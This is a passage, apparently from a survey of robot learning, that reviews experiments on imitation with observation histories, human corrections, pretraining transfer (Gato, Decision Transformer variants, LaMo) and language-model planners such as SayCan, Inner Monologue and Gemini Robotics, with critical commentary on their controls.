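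Robot policies are especially prone to this mistake because, at 20 commands a second, each command is usually almost the same as the one before. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A policy can score well in training by repeating its previous action, and then never start moving when it controls the robot.

Self-delusion and copying both make a model repeat what it has just done, but only self-delusion depends on a hidden task. Telling the model which lever is correct would remove the self-delusion. A driving network given its exact route can still copy, braking only when the brake light is already on.

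Researchers still disagree about why giving a policy past states can make it perform worse. In Park and Levine's simulations, policies that read the previous 24 states as well as the current one fitted the data better than policies without history, but could succeed less often. Overfitting can't explain this, because the supply of training data was unlimited. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may copy its past actions, or that a longer input may have more ways to differ from the training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes the same dispute and concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or an expert's corrections.

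### Memory and corrections on real robots

In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing past images affects a policy controlling a real two-armed robot. They chose four tasks that can't be done reliably without memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. They compared a policy that saw only the current images, one that also saw a long series of past images, and one of their own design. In their design, a separate vision-language model picks out a few important past moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and the policy sees no others.

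| Success rate | Current images only | Long history | Selected moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

On average, the long history did not help, even though the tasks require one. With it, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contain few of the histories that a robot's own mistakes produce. In a simulated password-entry task, they trained the network to output how many buttons it had pressed. It improved at this on new demonstrations, but on its own attempts its counting accuracy fell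 from 86% to 18%, and its success rate at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

On the mug task, the policy with the long history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, which seems to conflict with Park and Levine's result. The demonstrations may explain the difference. Several people with different habits recorded the mug demonstrations, while Park and Levine's scripted demonstrator kept to narrow paths. More demonstrations from that script may never include the situations that a policy's errors lead to.

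Human corrections supply those situations directly. The Meituan Robotics Team (2026), in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, trained a vision-language-action model on three tasks for a two-armed robot: spelling a word with letter blocks, folding a garment, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. After training on 400 successful demonstrations of folding, the robot never folded the garment within the two minutes allowed. Neither did π0.5, an earlier robot model trained on the same data. The team then let each model run while an operator watched, took over when it stalled or went wrong, and handed back control once it had recovered. Adding these corrections to the training data substantially improved both models on all three tasks. The gains soon levelled off for folding and the letter blocks but continued for the cable.

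In the cable task, when the operator saw a failure coming, they took over, moved the robot back to an earlier point and demonstrated the right continuation from there. Each correction came with the bad attempt it replaced, and the team trained the policy to favour the corrections and steer away from the bad attempts. This policy plugged in the cable in 21 of 30 attempts (70%). RECAP, a method that uses a value function to label actions as better than average, succeeded in 18 of 30 (60%) with the same recordings, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was wider, at 0.90 against 0.67, on a score that also counts grasping the cable and passing it between the arms.

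The policy in these robot tests received only the current camera images and arm positions. It had no record of past actions to copy or treat as evidence, so the corrections most likely helped by teaching it to recover from its own errors.

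## Whether pretraining helps with a new control task

Demonstrations and corrections take people's time. Premise 3 was that earlier training, on other control tasks or on text, reduces how many of them a robot needs for each new task. Gato couldn't learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, so Reed and colleagues tested the premise by fine-tuning the network. Other groups have tested it on games and simulated bodies.

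If a network that starts from a language model learns to fetch cups from fewer demonstrations than Decision Transformer, the text may have contained something useful about cups. But the language model may also have more parameters, or pretraining on almost any data may move the weights to values from which further training goes more smoothly, which researchers call a better initialisation. Distinguishing these explanations requires control conditions. Size can't be the reason if the same network does worse when trained from random weights, and the text can't be the reason if the network does equally well after pretraining on meaningless data.

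### Four tasks held out of Gato's training

Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from Gato's training data and then fine-tuned the network on recordings of each. They compared four starting points:

- a network pretrained on all of Gato's data
- a network pretrained only on other tasks from the same collection, such as other Atari games
- a network pretrained only on text and images, with no control data
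- a network with random weights

Each condition required training a new network, so the researchers used a version of Gato with 364 million parameters, less than a third of the full size. For every held-out task, they took a specialist agent's 2,000 best episodes, drew 1,000 at random, and then drew ever smaller subsets, down to a single episode. They repeated the draw three times. During fine-tuning, they ran the network in the environment every 100 steps and reported its best smoothed score. This inflates all the scores, since someone with only the recordings couldn't tell when to stop training.

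| Held-out task | Other tasks from the same collection | Text and images only | All of Gato's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart (DeepMind Control Suite) | Helped | No benefit | Helped most |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm (Meta-World) | Helped | Worse than random weights | Helped most, by a small margin |
| Collect apples in the right order (DeepMind Lab) | Came close to the maximum reward | Helped | No further gain |
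| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

Pretraining on other control tasks helped with three of the four new tasks, while pretraining on text and images helped only with the first-person 3D game. That game's images look fairly natural, so learning to caption photographs may have helped the network process them. In the cart and assembly tasks, the network's inputs are numbers such as joint positions, and learning to caption photographs doesn't help it process those.

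On the first two tasks, pretraining on all of Gato's data worked better than pretraining only on data from the same collection as the new task, so something from outside the collection was useful. It was probably the other control tasks, because pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with either task. Reed and colleagues didn't test a network pretrained on all the control data without the text and images, which would have settled this.

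The Gato paper suggests that pretraining failed on Boxing because the game looks so different from the rest of the data. If that is right, training on dozens of other Atari games doesn't carry over well even to another Atari game. The held-out tasks were also a fairly easy test of transfer, because each came from a collection that Gato had trained on extensively, with the same controls and often similar scenes.

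### Stacking the blue block on the green one

In all of Gato's stacking data, the robot puts the red block on the blue one. Reed and colleagues gave it a new task, putting blue on green, with shapes that weren't in the training data. A person steered the real arm with a 3D mouse for 2 hours and 45 minutes to record 500 demonstrations. After fine-tuning on these and on some simulated demonstrations, which improved the result, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A cloning network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never left a stable stack.

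The gap between Gato and the other network is large, but it doesn't show which part of the pretraining mattered. Gato had already been trained on about 15,000 successful stacks on the same real arm and 387,000 in simulation, so it only had to learn which block goes where, while the other network also had to learn to grasp.

Another experiment, in simulation, suggests that most of the benefit came from pretraining on stacking. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned several 364-million-parameter networks to stack the test shapes. The one pretrained only on stacking data did best overall, and after a single fine-tuning episode it matched an agent trained by offline reinforcement learning. Even a network pretrained only on the simulated bodies of the Control Suite beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after a lot of it. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that Gato wasn't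 using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot. For a network of this size, pretraining on a wider range of data seems to have hurt performance.

"A Generalist Agent" also tests how many episodes Gato needs when the goal stays the same and only the shapes are new. The network received the return of each episode as input, as in Decision Transformer, instead of training only on the successes. With 10 episodes it matched the policy that had supplied the demonstrations, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better. With 5,000 its performance fell slightly.

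In simulation, larger networks needed fewer episodes. The 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than the other two, though the 364-million version overfitted with only one episode. All three sizes were pretrained, so these results don't show whether a large network with random weights would also have learned faster than a small one.

### Forty-one Atari games, then five more

Lee and colleagues tested transfer between games more thoroughly with the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. They trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, using recordings of agents at every stage of learning, including bad play.

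No single target return would suit 41 different games, so the network predicts the return-to-go itself before it predicts the action. As in Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, the program shifts this prediction towards better outcomes, here by multiplying the probability of each return R by

exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low is −20 and R_high is 100. A return 12 points higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight, and one 60 points higher gets about 148 times. Lee and colleagues apply the weights at every step, so the target rises or falls with the state of the game. Their formula has the same range and strength for every game. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, instead work out a target for each game from the recordings, and report better play on a wide range of games without any extra training.

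The network reached 126% of human performance, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games, so a few very high scores don't dominate. The network outscored a behavioral cloning version on 31 of the 41 games, but separate agents trained on one game each did better. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run.

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" fine-tuned a pretrained network on five games left out of its pretraining: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. For each game, the fine-tuning used 1% of the recorded play, both good and bad. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer did best of the methods tested, and larger versions adapted better than smaller ones.

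Lee and colleagues' test has a weak baseline. The only network they trained from scratch on the new games used CQL, the value-based method, so it may have done worse than the Decision Transformer because of its method or because it had no pretraining. CQL with pretraining did beat CQL without it, which is a fairer comparison and suggests that practice on other games helps. But the test did not include a Decision Transformer trained from scratch, and in Reed and colleagues' test on Boxing, a network with the same design as Gato but no pretraining did best.

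### Pooling data from agents with different moves

Transfer is easier when the tasks stay the same and only the body changes. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They created eight agents with different sets of moves. Some could step diagonally, for example, while others could only turn and go forward. No single agent had enough recordings to train a good policy.

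Because all the agents see the same grid, Hoepner and colleagues could train one network on the recordings of six agents together. Given an instruction and the type of agent, the network predicts the next three observations. A small separate model for each agent then identifies which of that agent's moves leads from one observation to the next. Training on the pooled data improved task completion by up to 42.2% over a policy trained on a single agent's data.

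The first network needs information about what each agent can do, or it will plan a diagonal step for an agent that can't make one. The transfer requires less generalization than Gato's, since the pooled recordings already cover the same kinds of task. But all the extra data come from other agents acting in the same world, so the gain can't come from text or a larger language model.

### Starting from a language model

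In the Gato experiments, training a network from scratch on text helped little. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), by Li and colleagues, describes a policy that instead starts from the weights of a finished language model. After fine-tuning on 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome, a simulated household, it succeeded more often than policies without a language model. Its lead was largest on new tasks that combined goals in ways the demonstrations hadn't. The approach also outperformed a baseline on BabyAI.

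Knowledge from text could well help with household goals. But the VirtualHome baselines were simple feedforward networks and an LSTM, so the pretrained model's lead might come from the transformer architecture or its size. Comparing it with the same transformer trained from random weights would test whether pretraining helped.

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that pretraining on text helped a simulated body walk, though it is harder to see why it would. They started Decision Transformer from pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on the same D4RL and Atari data as Chen and colleagues. The weights came from either GPT-2 (the survey was wrong to say BERT) or ChibiT, a network with the same design as Decision Transformer that they had trained on Wikipedia for six hours.

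Across the nine D4RL datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, while the pretrained models ChibiT and GPT-2 averaged 78.3 and 80.1. ChibiT is the same size as Decision Transformer, so its 3.6-point gain can't come from extra parameters. GPT-2 has 144 times as many parameters and added only 1.8 points. Pretraining also shortened training, which took 43 minutes with ChibiT on one walking task and 3 hours and 14 minutes with random weights. When Reid and colleagues tried several sizes, larger networks with random weights did worse, probably because they overfitted, while larger pretrained networks did somewhat better.

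To test whether language was special, they also started from ImageGPT, a network like GPT-2 trained to predict image pixels. It averaged 3.7, and they concluded that language resembles recorded behaviour in a way that images don't. That conclusion doesn't follow, because ImageGPT did far worse than random weights. The result shows that a bad starting point can ruin training. It doesn't show that a good one has to come from language.

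### Random symbols instead of Wikipedia

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the missing control, using Reid and colleagues' code for the fine-tuning. Instead of pretraining on Wikipedia, the network learned to predict sequences from a Markov chain with 100 symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities were set at random, so the sequences had no words, no grammar and no connection with walking. In a second version, each symbol was drawn at random regardless of what came before it, so earlier symbols gave no help in predicting the next one.

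| Pretraining of Decision Transformer | Average score over 12 D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

Each score is an average over 20 training runs. Pretraining on random symbols worked at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia, and pretraining on the Markov chain worked better with a quarter as many updates. Making each symbol in the chain depend on the previous five, which is a little more like real language, didn't help.

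The gain in Reid and colleagues' experiment therefore came from a better initialisation. Nobody has fully explained why pretraining on random symbols improves the initialisation, but the researchers suspect that it makes later optimisation smoother. Similar pretraining on made-up states and actions also helped CQL, which uses an ordinary feedforward network instead of a transformer, raising its score from 78.0 to 84.9. Even without pretraining, CQL scored higher than Decision Transformer did with the best pretraining in the table.

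### LaMo, and what scrambled text can do

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that language does matter if fine-tuning preserves what the model learned from it. Their system, LaMo, starts Decision Transformer from GPT-2, freezes GPT-2's weights, and adds a small number of trainable parameters (0.7% of the total) to the attention layers. LaMo also has larger input and output layers, and on some tasks it is trained on text prediction during fine-tuning.

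The benefit of pretraining was clearest when data were scarce. Trained on 0.5% to 10% of the usual recordings of three walking bodies, LaMo scored 57.4 on average, CQL 51.3 and Decision Transformer 39.4. With all the data, LaMo scored 63.3 and CQL 63.1.

LaMo's lead also depends on the scoring method. On a simulated kitchen task, it beat Decision Transformer by about 12 points when Shi and colleagues averaged scores from the end of training, but by about 5 when they averaged each method's three best checkpoints. So more than half of the 12-point lead came from LaMo keeping its performance late in training while Decision Transformer got worse. Training so few weights may be enough to explain this, regardless of what the model had learned in pretraining.

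In one control, Shi and colleagues started from ImageGPT and got about the same average on Atari as when starting from random weights. They also trained two networks with GPT-2's architecture, one on Wikipedia text for a limited time and one on the same text with its words shuffled. Given the opening "Hello, my name is Tom", the second produced strings such as "The, was of the from on to in". Both networks still did about as well as Decision Transformer, but worse than LaMo on some tasks.

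They conclude that a model with better command of language is a better starting point for control. The shuffled text is weak evidence for that, because GPT-2 also had much more training than either of the networks they built. Comparing ordered with shuffled text isolates the effect of language, and they report no clear difference between the two. Language may still have helped, especially with little data, but initialisation and the small number of trainable weights could account for most of the gain.

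### Which part of a vision-language model helps

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* has the best controls of these studies because all the networks it compares have the same design. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech built the Generalist Embodied Agent in December 2024 from LLaVA-OneVision, a model pretrained on images and text. They fine-tuned it on 2.2 million successful episodes from robot arms, navigation, video games and Android phones.

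They used a version of the model with 500 million parameters and about a third of the data. They compared keeping all the pretrained weights, only those of the part that processes images, only those of the language model, and none. Most columns in the table show the percentage of tasks completed, while the video game results are percentages of an expert's score.

| Pretrained weights kept | Picking up objects in a simulated house | Robot arm following instructions | Video games (Procgen) | Android phone | BabyAI |
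|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Image part only | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Language part only | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| None | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

Size can't explain any of these differences. The language weights alone barely helped with the robots and the games, and helped most on the phone, where the screen is full of text. The image weights alone helped everywhere. Szot and colleagues think this is because the tests use unfamiliar scenes, and it is hard to learn to interpret images from control data alone.

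Yet once the image weights were in place, adding the language weights helped a great deal on every task except the games. On the robot arm, the score rose from 13 to 48. The two parts had been trained together, so the language part had learned to use the image part's output, and that connection may matter more than anything it learned about the world from text. The study has no control with meaningless pretraining, which would help separate these two effects. In a separate test, full-sized base models trained on different web data produced nearly equal agents, which suggests that the exact choice of web data didn't matter much.

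The same study tested transfer between control tasks by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, either on all the domains or on a single domain. The model fine-tuned on all the domains did better on every task. It gained 12.5 points on the robot arm and between 0.8 and 2.6 points on the other four tasks. The other domains included a great deal of robot manipulation data, so training on other tasks helped most when they resembled the new one, as it had in Gato's experiments with blocks.

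Szot and colleagues then let the full-sized agent, with about 7 billion parameters, practise in simulators, using online reinforcement learning on three groups of tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in a simulated house | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Video games (Procgen) | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| Choosing a robot's next skill from an instruction | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Average of the remaining tasks | 69.5 | 70.5 |

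The agent had no simulator practice on Atari, where it reached 32.7% of expert performance. Gato had scored 31% and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer 85%, though the three didn't train on the same recordings.

Online reinforcement learning did not replace fine-tuning on demonstrations. It raised the 500-million-parameter agent's success rate at picking up objects from 57% to 83%. But when Szot and colleagues applied the same method directly to the vision-language model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations, the model scored below 57%. Training the agent on its own recorded attempts, without new live trials, made it worse, both with fine-tuning on 10,000 successful attempts and with offline reinforcement learning on 10,000 attempts that included failures.

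## SayCan: a language model ranks what the robot is able to do

The networks in the last section started from a language model but still had to learn to act from recordings. In SayCan, Ahn and colleagues left the language model unchanged and used it only to rank the robot's skills as possible next steps. SayCan is therefore a fairly direct test of premise 4, that knowledge gained from text can be used to select actions that work in the scene at hand. The language model, PaLM, receives no camera images, so all information about the particular kitchen has to come from elsewhere.

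### Two scores for every skill

SayCan presents planning to PaLM as a dialogue to continue. In each of the prompt's 17 examples, a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot replies with a numbered list of skills, usually ending in "done". The user's instruction comes next, followed by the start of a new list. Then a loop runs:

1. For every skill, PaLM gives the probability that the skill's label is the next item in the list.
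2. For every skill, an affordance function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers and chooses the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot carries out that skill, and the program adds its label to the list. The loop repeats from step 1 until "done" has the highest product.

If PaLM wrote its plans freely, they might include steps the robot can't do. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a request for an apple, for which a language model might suggest buying one at a shop. SayCan prevents this by having PaLM score a fixed set of labels instead.

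The examples in the prompt mostly show PaLM the format. Ahn and colleagues tested this on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. Without any examples, SayCan planned 10% of them correctly, or about half if plans did not have to end with "done". One example raised the figure to 64%, four to 82% and all 17 to 88%. The simulator supplied affordance scores that matched the right answer, so the test was easier than a real kitchen.

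For picking things up, the affordance function is a value function trained by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 at the end of an episode if the robot did what the label says, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is

1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

so an estimate of the expected reward is also an estimate of the chance of success. When the robot faces an apple and a can of Red Bull, the skills for picking up each of them get high values. When it is driving through an empty part of the room, no picking skill does.

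The other skills use simple rules. Ahn and colleagues score driving by distance on a scale of 100 metres, so any place in a kitchen scores close to 1. They always give putting something down a score of 1.0, reasoning that PaLM can infer from the list whether the robot has picked something up, and they always give "done" a score of 0.1. Another rule blocks skills that would have no effect, such as driving to the table when the robot is already there.

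### A request for help with a spill

When a user reported a spill and asked for help, SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop. The scores below are invented to show how the loop could produce that plan. The robot starts with no sponge in view.

| Skill | PaLM's score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
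| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

PaLM gives its highest score to picking up the sponge, but the robot can't grasp a sponge that isn't in front of it, so driving to the sponge has the highest combined score. Once the robot is there, the affordance score for picking up the sponge might rise to 0.9, and PaLM's score might rise to 0.8 because the list of steps now begins with finding a sponge. The product, 0.72, is now the highest, so the robot picks up the sponge. Bringing the sponge to the user has the highest product in the third round.

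In the fourth round, suppose PaLM gives 0.9 to "done" and 0.05 to "put down the sponge". Multiplying these by their feasibility scores, 0.1 and 1, gives 0.09 and 0.05, so the robot stops. If PaLM had given "done" only 0.4, its product would have been 0.04, and the robot would have put the sponge down first. Ahn and colleagues set the feasibility score for "done" low so that it is chosen when no other skill is feasible, but this also biases SayCan against stopping.

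### What the product assumes

Say that a skill makes progress if it brings the robot closer to fulfilling the instruction. Then

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that PaLM gives its label, and that a failed skill never makes progress. The last term is then 0, which leaves

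P(progress) ∝ P(success | state, label) × P(label | instruction)

Only the order of the products matters, so a constant factor shared by all skills would make no difference.

SayCan's formula treats failure as zero progress, so it ignores any harm a failure causes. Suppose the robot always manages to pick up a closed can but manages an open, half-full one only half the time. If PaLM gives 0.4 to the closed can and 0.8 to the open one, multiplying by the success rates gives both a score of 0.4, even though a failed grasp of the open can may cause a second spill.

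The scores also have to be comparable between skills. PaLM's score is the probability of a piece of text, which differs from the probability that the skill would help. Suppose PaLM gives soda a probability of 60% and water 40%. If the robot has skills for three sodas, each may get 20%, so water scores highest. Ahn and colleagues also warn that a misspelled label, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the scores, and that a prompt that mentions apples too often biases them towards apples.

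SayCan's affordance scores come from a value function whose raw output for picking didn't work as a probability, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled it by hand, mapping 0.2 to 0 and 0.5 to 1. As a result, a raw value of 0.5, which should mean an even chance of success, counts as certain success. The value function also estimates how often the policy trained with it in simulation succeeds, but the robot runs a different policy, trained by behavioral cloning, which succeeded more often. The product of the affordance score and the language model's score is therefore better understood as a way of ranking skills than as a probability.

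SayCan picks the skill with the highest score at each step, which may not be the first skill of the best plan. Suppose skill A scores 0.6 and the best skill to follow it scores 0.3, while skill B scores 0.4 and its best follow-up scores 0.9. SayCan picks A, although the product of the scores is 0.18 for the plan starting with A and 0.36 for the plan starting with B. Trajectory Transformer can compare whole sequences of actions because it predicts the states they lead to. SayCan doesn't predict what the camera will show after a skill, so it can compute affordance scores only for the current state.

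Any planning ahead therefore has to come from PaLM. In one run, the robot had to take rice chips out of a drawer. It has only one arm, so it had to put the chips on the counter, close the drawer and pick the chips up again. SayCan found this sequence with the help of drawer examples in the prompt.

### 101 instructions in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five places, in a real office kitchen and in a mock copy of it where they had also trained the skills. A plan counted as correct if at least two of three raters agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. An execution counted as successful if at least two of three raters agreed, after watching the robot, that it had fulfilled the instruction. The table gives the results in the mock kitchen.

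| Kind of instruction | Example | Planned | Executed | Planned without affordance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill (15) | Let go of the coke can | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Abstract nouns (15) | Bring me a fruit | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs (15) | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Explicit wording (15) | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 87% | 93% |
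| Dependent on the current state (11) | Put the coke on the counter, with the can already in hand | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Crowd-sourced (15) | My favourite drink is Red Bull, bring one | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Many steps (15) | Bring me an apple, a coke and a water bottle | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All (101) | | 84% | 74% | 67% |

In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of instructions correctly and executed 60% successfully. Planning hardly changed from the mock kitchen, which isn't surprising because PaLM receives the same text in both. The robot's motor skills declined much more. For instructions with explicit wording, planning stayed at 93%, but execution fell from 87% to 47%.

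Affordance scores helped most on the 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the current state. Several of these use the same sentence but start from different situations, such as with the can on the table or already in the gripper. PaLM can't distinguish these situations. It planned two of the 11 instructions correctly without affordance scores and seven with them.

Overall, the affordance scores added 17 points to the planning success rate, but that comparison slightly overstates their benefit. Ahn and colleagues also let PaLM write its steps freely, without affordance scores, and matched each one to the skill with the closest meaning. This method planned correctly 74% of the time, 10 points below SayCan.

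About three quarters of the plans were therefore right without any information about the scene. One reason is that most of the instructions can be solved in much the same way wherever the robot starts, by finding the object, picking it up and taking it somewhere. Another is that Ahn and colleagues assumed the robot already knows where everything is, so "Find a sponge" sends it to stored coordinates without any search. The results are good evidence that a language model can break a household request into sensible steps. The evidence that affordance scores can fit those steps to the scene is weaker, since it relies heavily on 11 instructions.

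The cloned policy succeeded 0% of the time when given the raw instruction. Matching the instruction to the nearest command the policy knew worked for 60% of the single-skill instructions and for none of the others. These results show that PaLM was necessary in this system. They are weak evidence about whether one network could follow long instructions, because Ahn and colleagues had trained this policy only on short commands.

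### Replacing the language model

Ahn and colleagues then replaced PaLM with FLAN, an older language model with 137 billion parameters that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The planning success rate fell to 70% and the execution success rate to 61%. They describe PaLM as halving the errors. PaLM did cut planning errors by about half, from 30% to 16%, but it cut execution errors by only a third, from 39% to 26%, since a better language model doesn't improve the robot's physical skills.

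They took this as the first sign that progress in language models would carry over to robots. Model size alone doesn't explain the progress. When PaLM wrote its plans freely, the version with 8 billion parameters got 38% right, the 62-billion version 72% and the 540-billion version 74%. The largest version had nearly nine times as many parameters as the 62-billion one but got only two more instructions right. FLAN got 43% in the same test, far below the 62-billion PaLM, even though FLAN is larger, so the training data probably mattered more than size.

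PaLM also let SayCan handle requests in other languages. Ahn and colleagues translated three requests into Chinese, French and Spanish, and SayCan planned correctly for eight of the nine translations. It failed only on the French request for help with a spilled coke.

### Where SayCan failed

PaLM caused 65% of the planning errors, and the affordance scores caused the other 35%. PaLM's most common mistake on long tasks was to stop early, for example after bringing one of two objects. This happened even though "done" has a low fixed affordance score, so PaLM must score it about ten times as high as a feasible skill with an affordance score near 1 for "done" to be chosen over that skill.

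PaLM also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, and with indirect descriptions such as drinks with caffeine. Ahn and colleagues found that it helped to have PaLM write a short explanation before scoring the skills. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, this version chose a lime soda. They show a few such successes but don't report how often the method worked.

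Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan by supplying labels, affordance scores and a few example plans. In 21 attempts at drawer tasks, SayCan planned correctly every time but carried out the plan successfully 33% of the time. It hid a can of 7up in the drawer in 83% of attempts but never put away both a coke and a pepsi. When it failed, the robot usually hadn't opened the drawer far enough or hadn't closed it completely. The affordance scores didn't reflect this risk, because their rule counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer.

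SayCan also gets little feedback when a skill fails. Suppose the sponge slips out of the gripper. The list of steps still contains "pick up the sponge", so PaLM gives a high score to bringing the sponge to the user and a low score to picking it up again. The affordance score for driving depends only on distance, so the robot sets off with an empty gripper.

SayCan also cannot do anything outside its skill list. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills for picking, placing, rearranging, driving and using drawers, and left out those that were too unreliable. None of the skill families they describe covers wiping, so the robot can bring a sponge to the spill, but the user has to clean it up.

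### Reporting the outcome to the planner

Three months after SayCan, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used the same kitchen setup, with PaLM and the affordance scores, but added feedback on each skill to PaLM's prompt. After the robot tries a skill, a learned image classifier detects whether it succeeded, and the result is added as text. A second version also lists the objects in view. If the robot drops the sponge, the failure is recorded in the prompt, and PaLM can try again or choose another skill.

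They compared the systems over 120 runs in the kitchen. In some, a person deliberately made skills fail.

| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling objects and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
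| Handling objects and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Each cell has only a handful of runs, so the individual rows are unreliable, but SayCan clearly did much worse under disturbance. It succeeded in only one of the three disturbed groups, and there only 12.5% of the time. In the last column, a person supplied the object lists, which is more help than a robot would normally have. The middle column, where the system had only the classifier, is a fairer estimate of what the 2022 system could do alone.

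The two kinds of report solve different problems. An updated object list shows objects that were hidden at first, while a report of failure prompts the robot to repeat the movement. Huang and colleagues tested both on a different robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted food from condiments, with random errors added to its movements. The robot succeeded 20% of the time when the planner saw only a list of objects made at the start. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, reporting success or failure instead raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%.

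A simulated version bears more directly on premise 4. Huang and colleagues compared a language model that chose pick-and-place steps with CLIPort, a policy trained directly on whole instructions. On four kinds of instruction that were absent from training, CLIPort scored 0%, even when a perfect signal told it when to stop. The language model with progress reports put blocks in matching bowls 82% of the time and in mismatched bowls 86% of the time, but it succeeded only 6% of the time when asked to stack all the blocks in a given corner. Its knowledge from text was enough to interpret the new instructions, but not to keep the stacked blocks from falling.

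Feedback introduced new errors. If the classifier wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated a completed skill. If it wrongly reported success, PaLM planned its next steps as if the skill had worked. PaLM also sometimes ignored the report and proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene.

### Planners that watch the robot

Later systems kept the division between a planner and an executor but replaced most of the parts. One reason to keep the division is that action models still struggle with long tasks. Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* that early errors compound rapidly over a long task, even after fine-tuning on large sets of human demonstrations.

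*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, describes a planner called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model that receives camera images as well as the user's request. The planner breaks the task into steps and sends each one, in ordinary language, to a vision-language-action model that turns it into motion. The planner then uses the images to check whether the step is finished. The system has no fixed list of skills and no affordance score. Any sentence can be an instruction, so the planner itself has to limit its instructions to what the robot can do.

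The team tested this on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. Some tasks required a web search, such as sorting rubbish by local rules, and others required the robot to remember a scene and restore it. The action model alone reached progress scores of at most 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. These scores include partly finished tasks, so they are a more lenient measure than SayCan's success rates.

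The team also ran the system with an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner. The table shows the percentage of steps that failed for each reason.

| Reason for failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model couldn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
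| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Replacing only the planner halved the errors, as it did in the comparison of PaLM and FLAN. Most of the gain came from better plans. Although both systems used the same action model, it failed less often with the better planner, perhaps because clearer instructions are easier to carry out. With that planner, planning and motion caused equal shares of the remaining failures.

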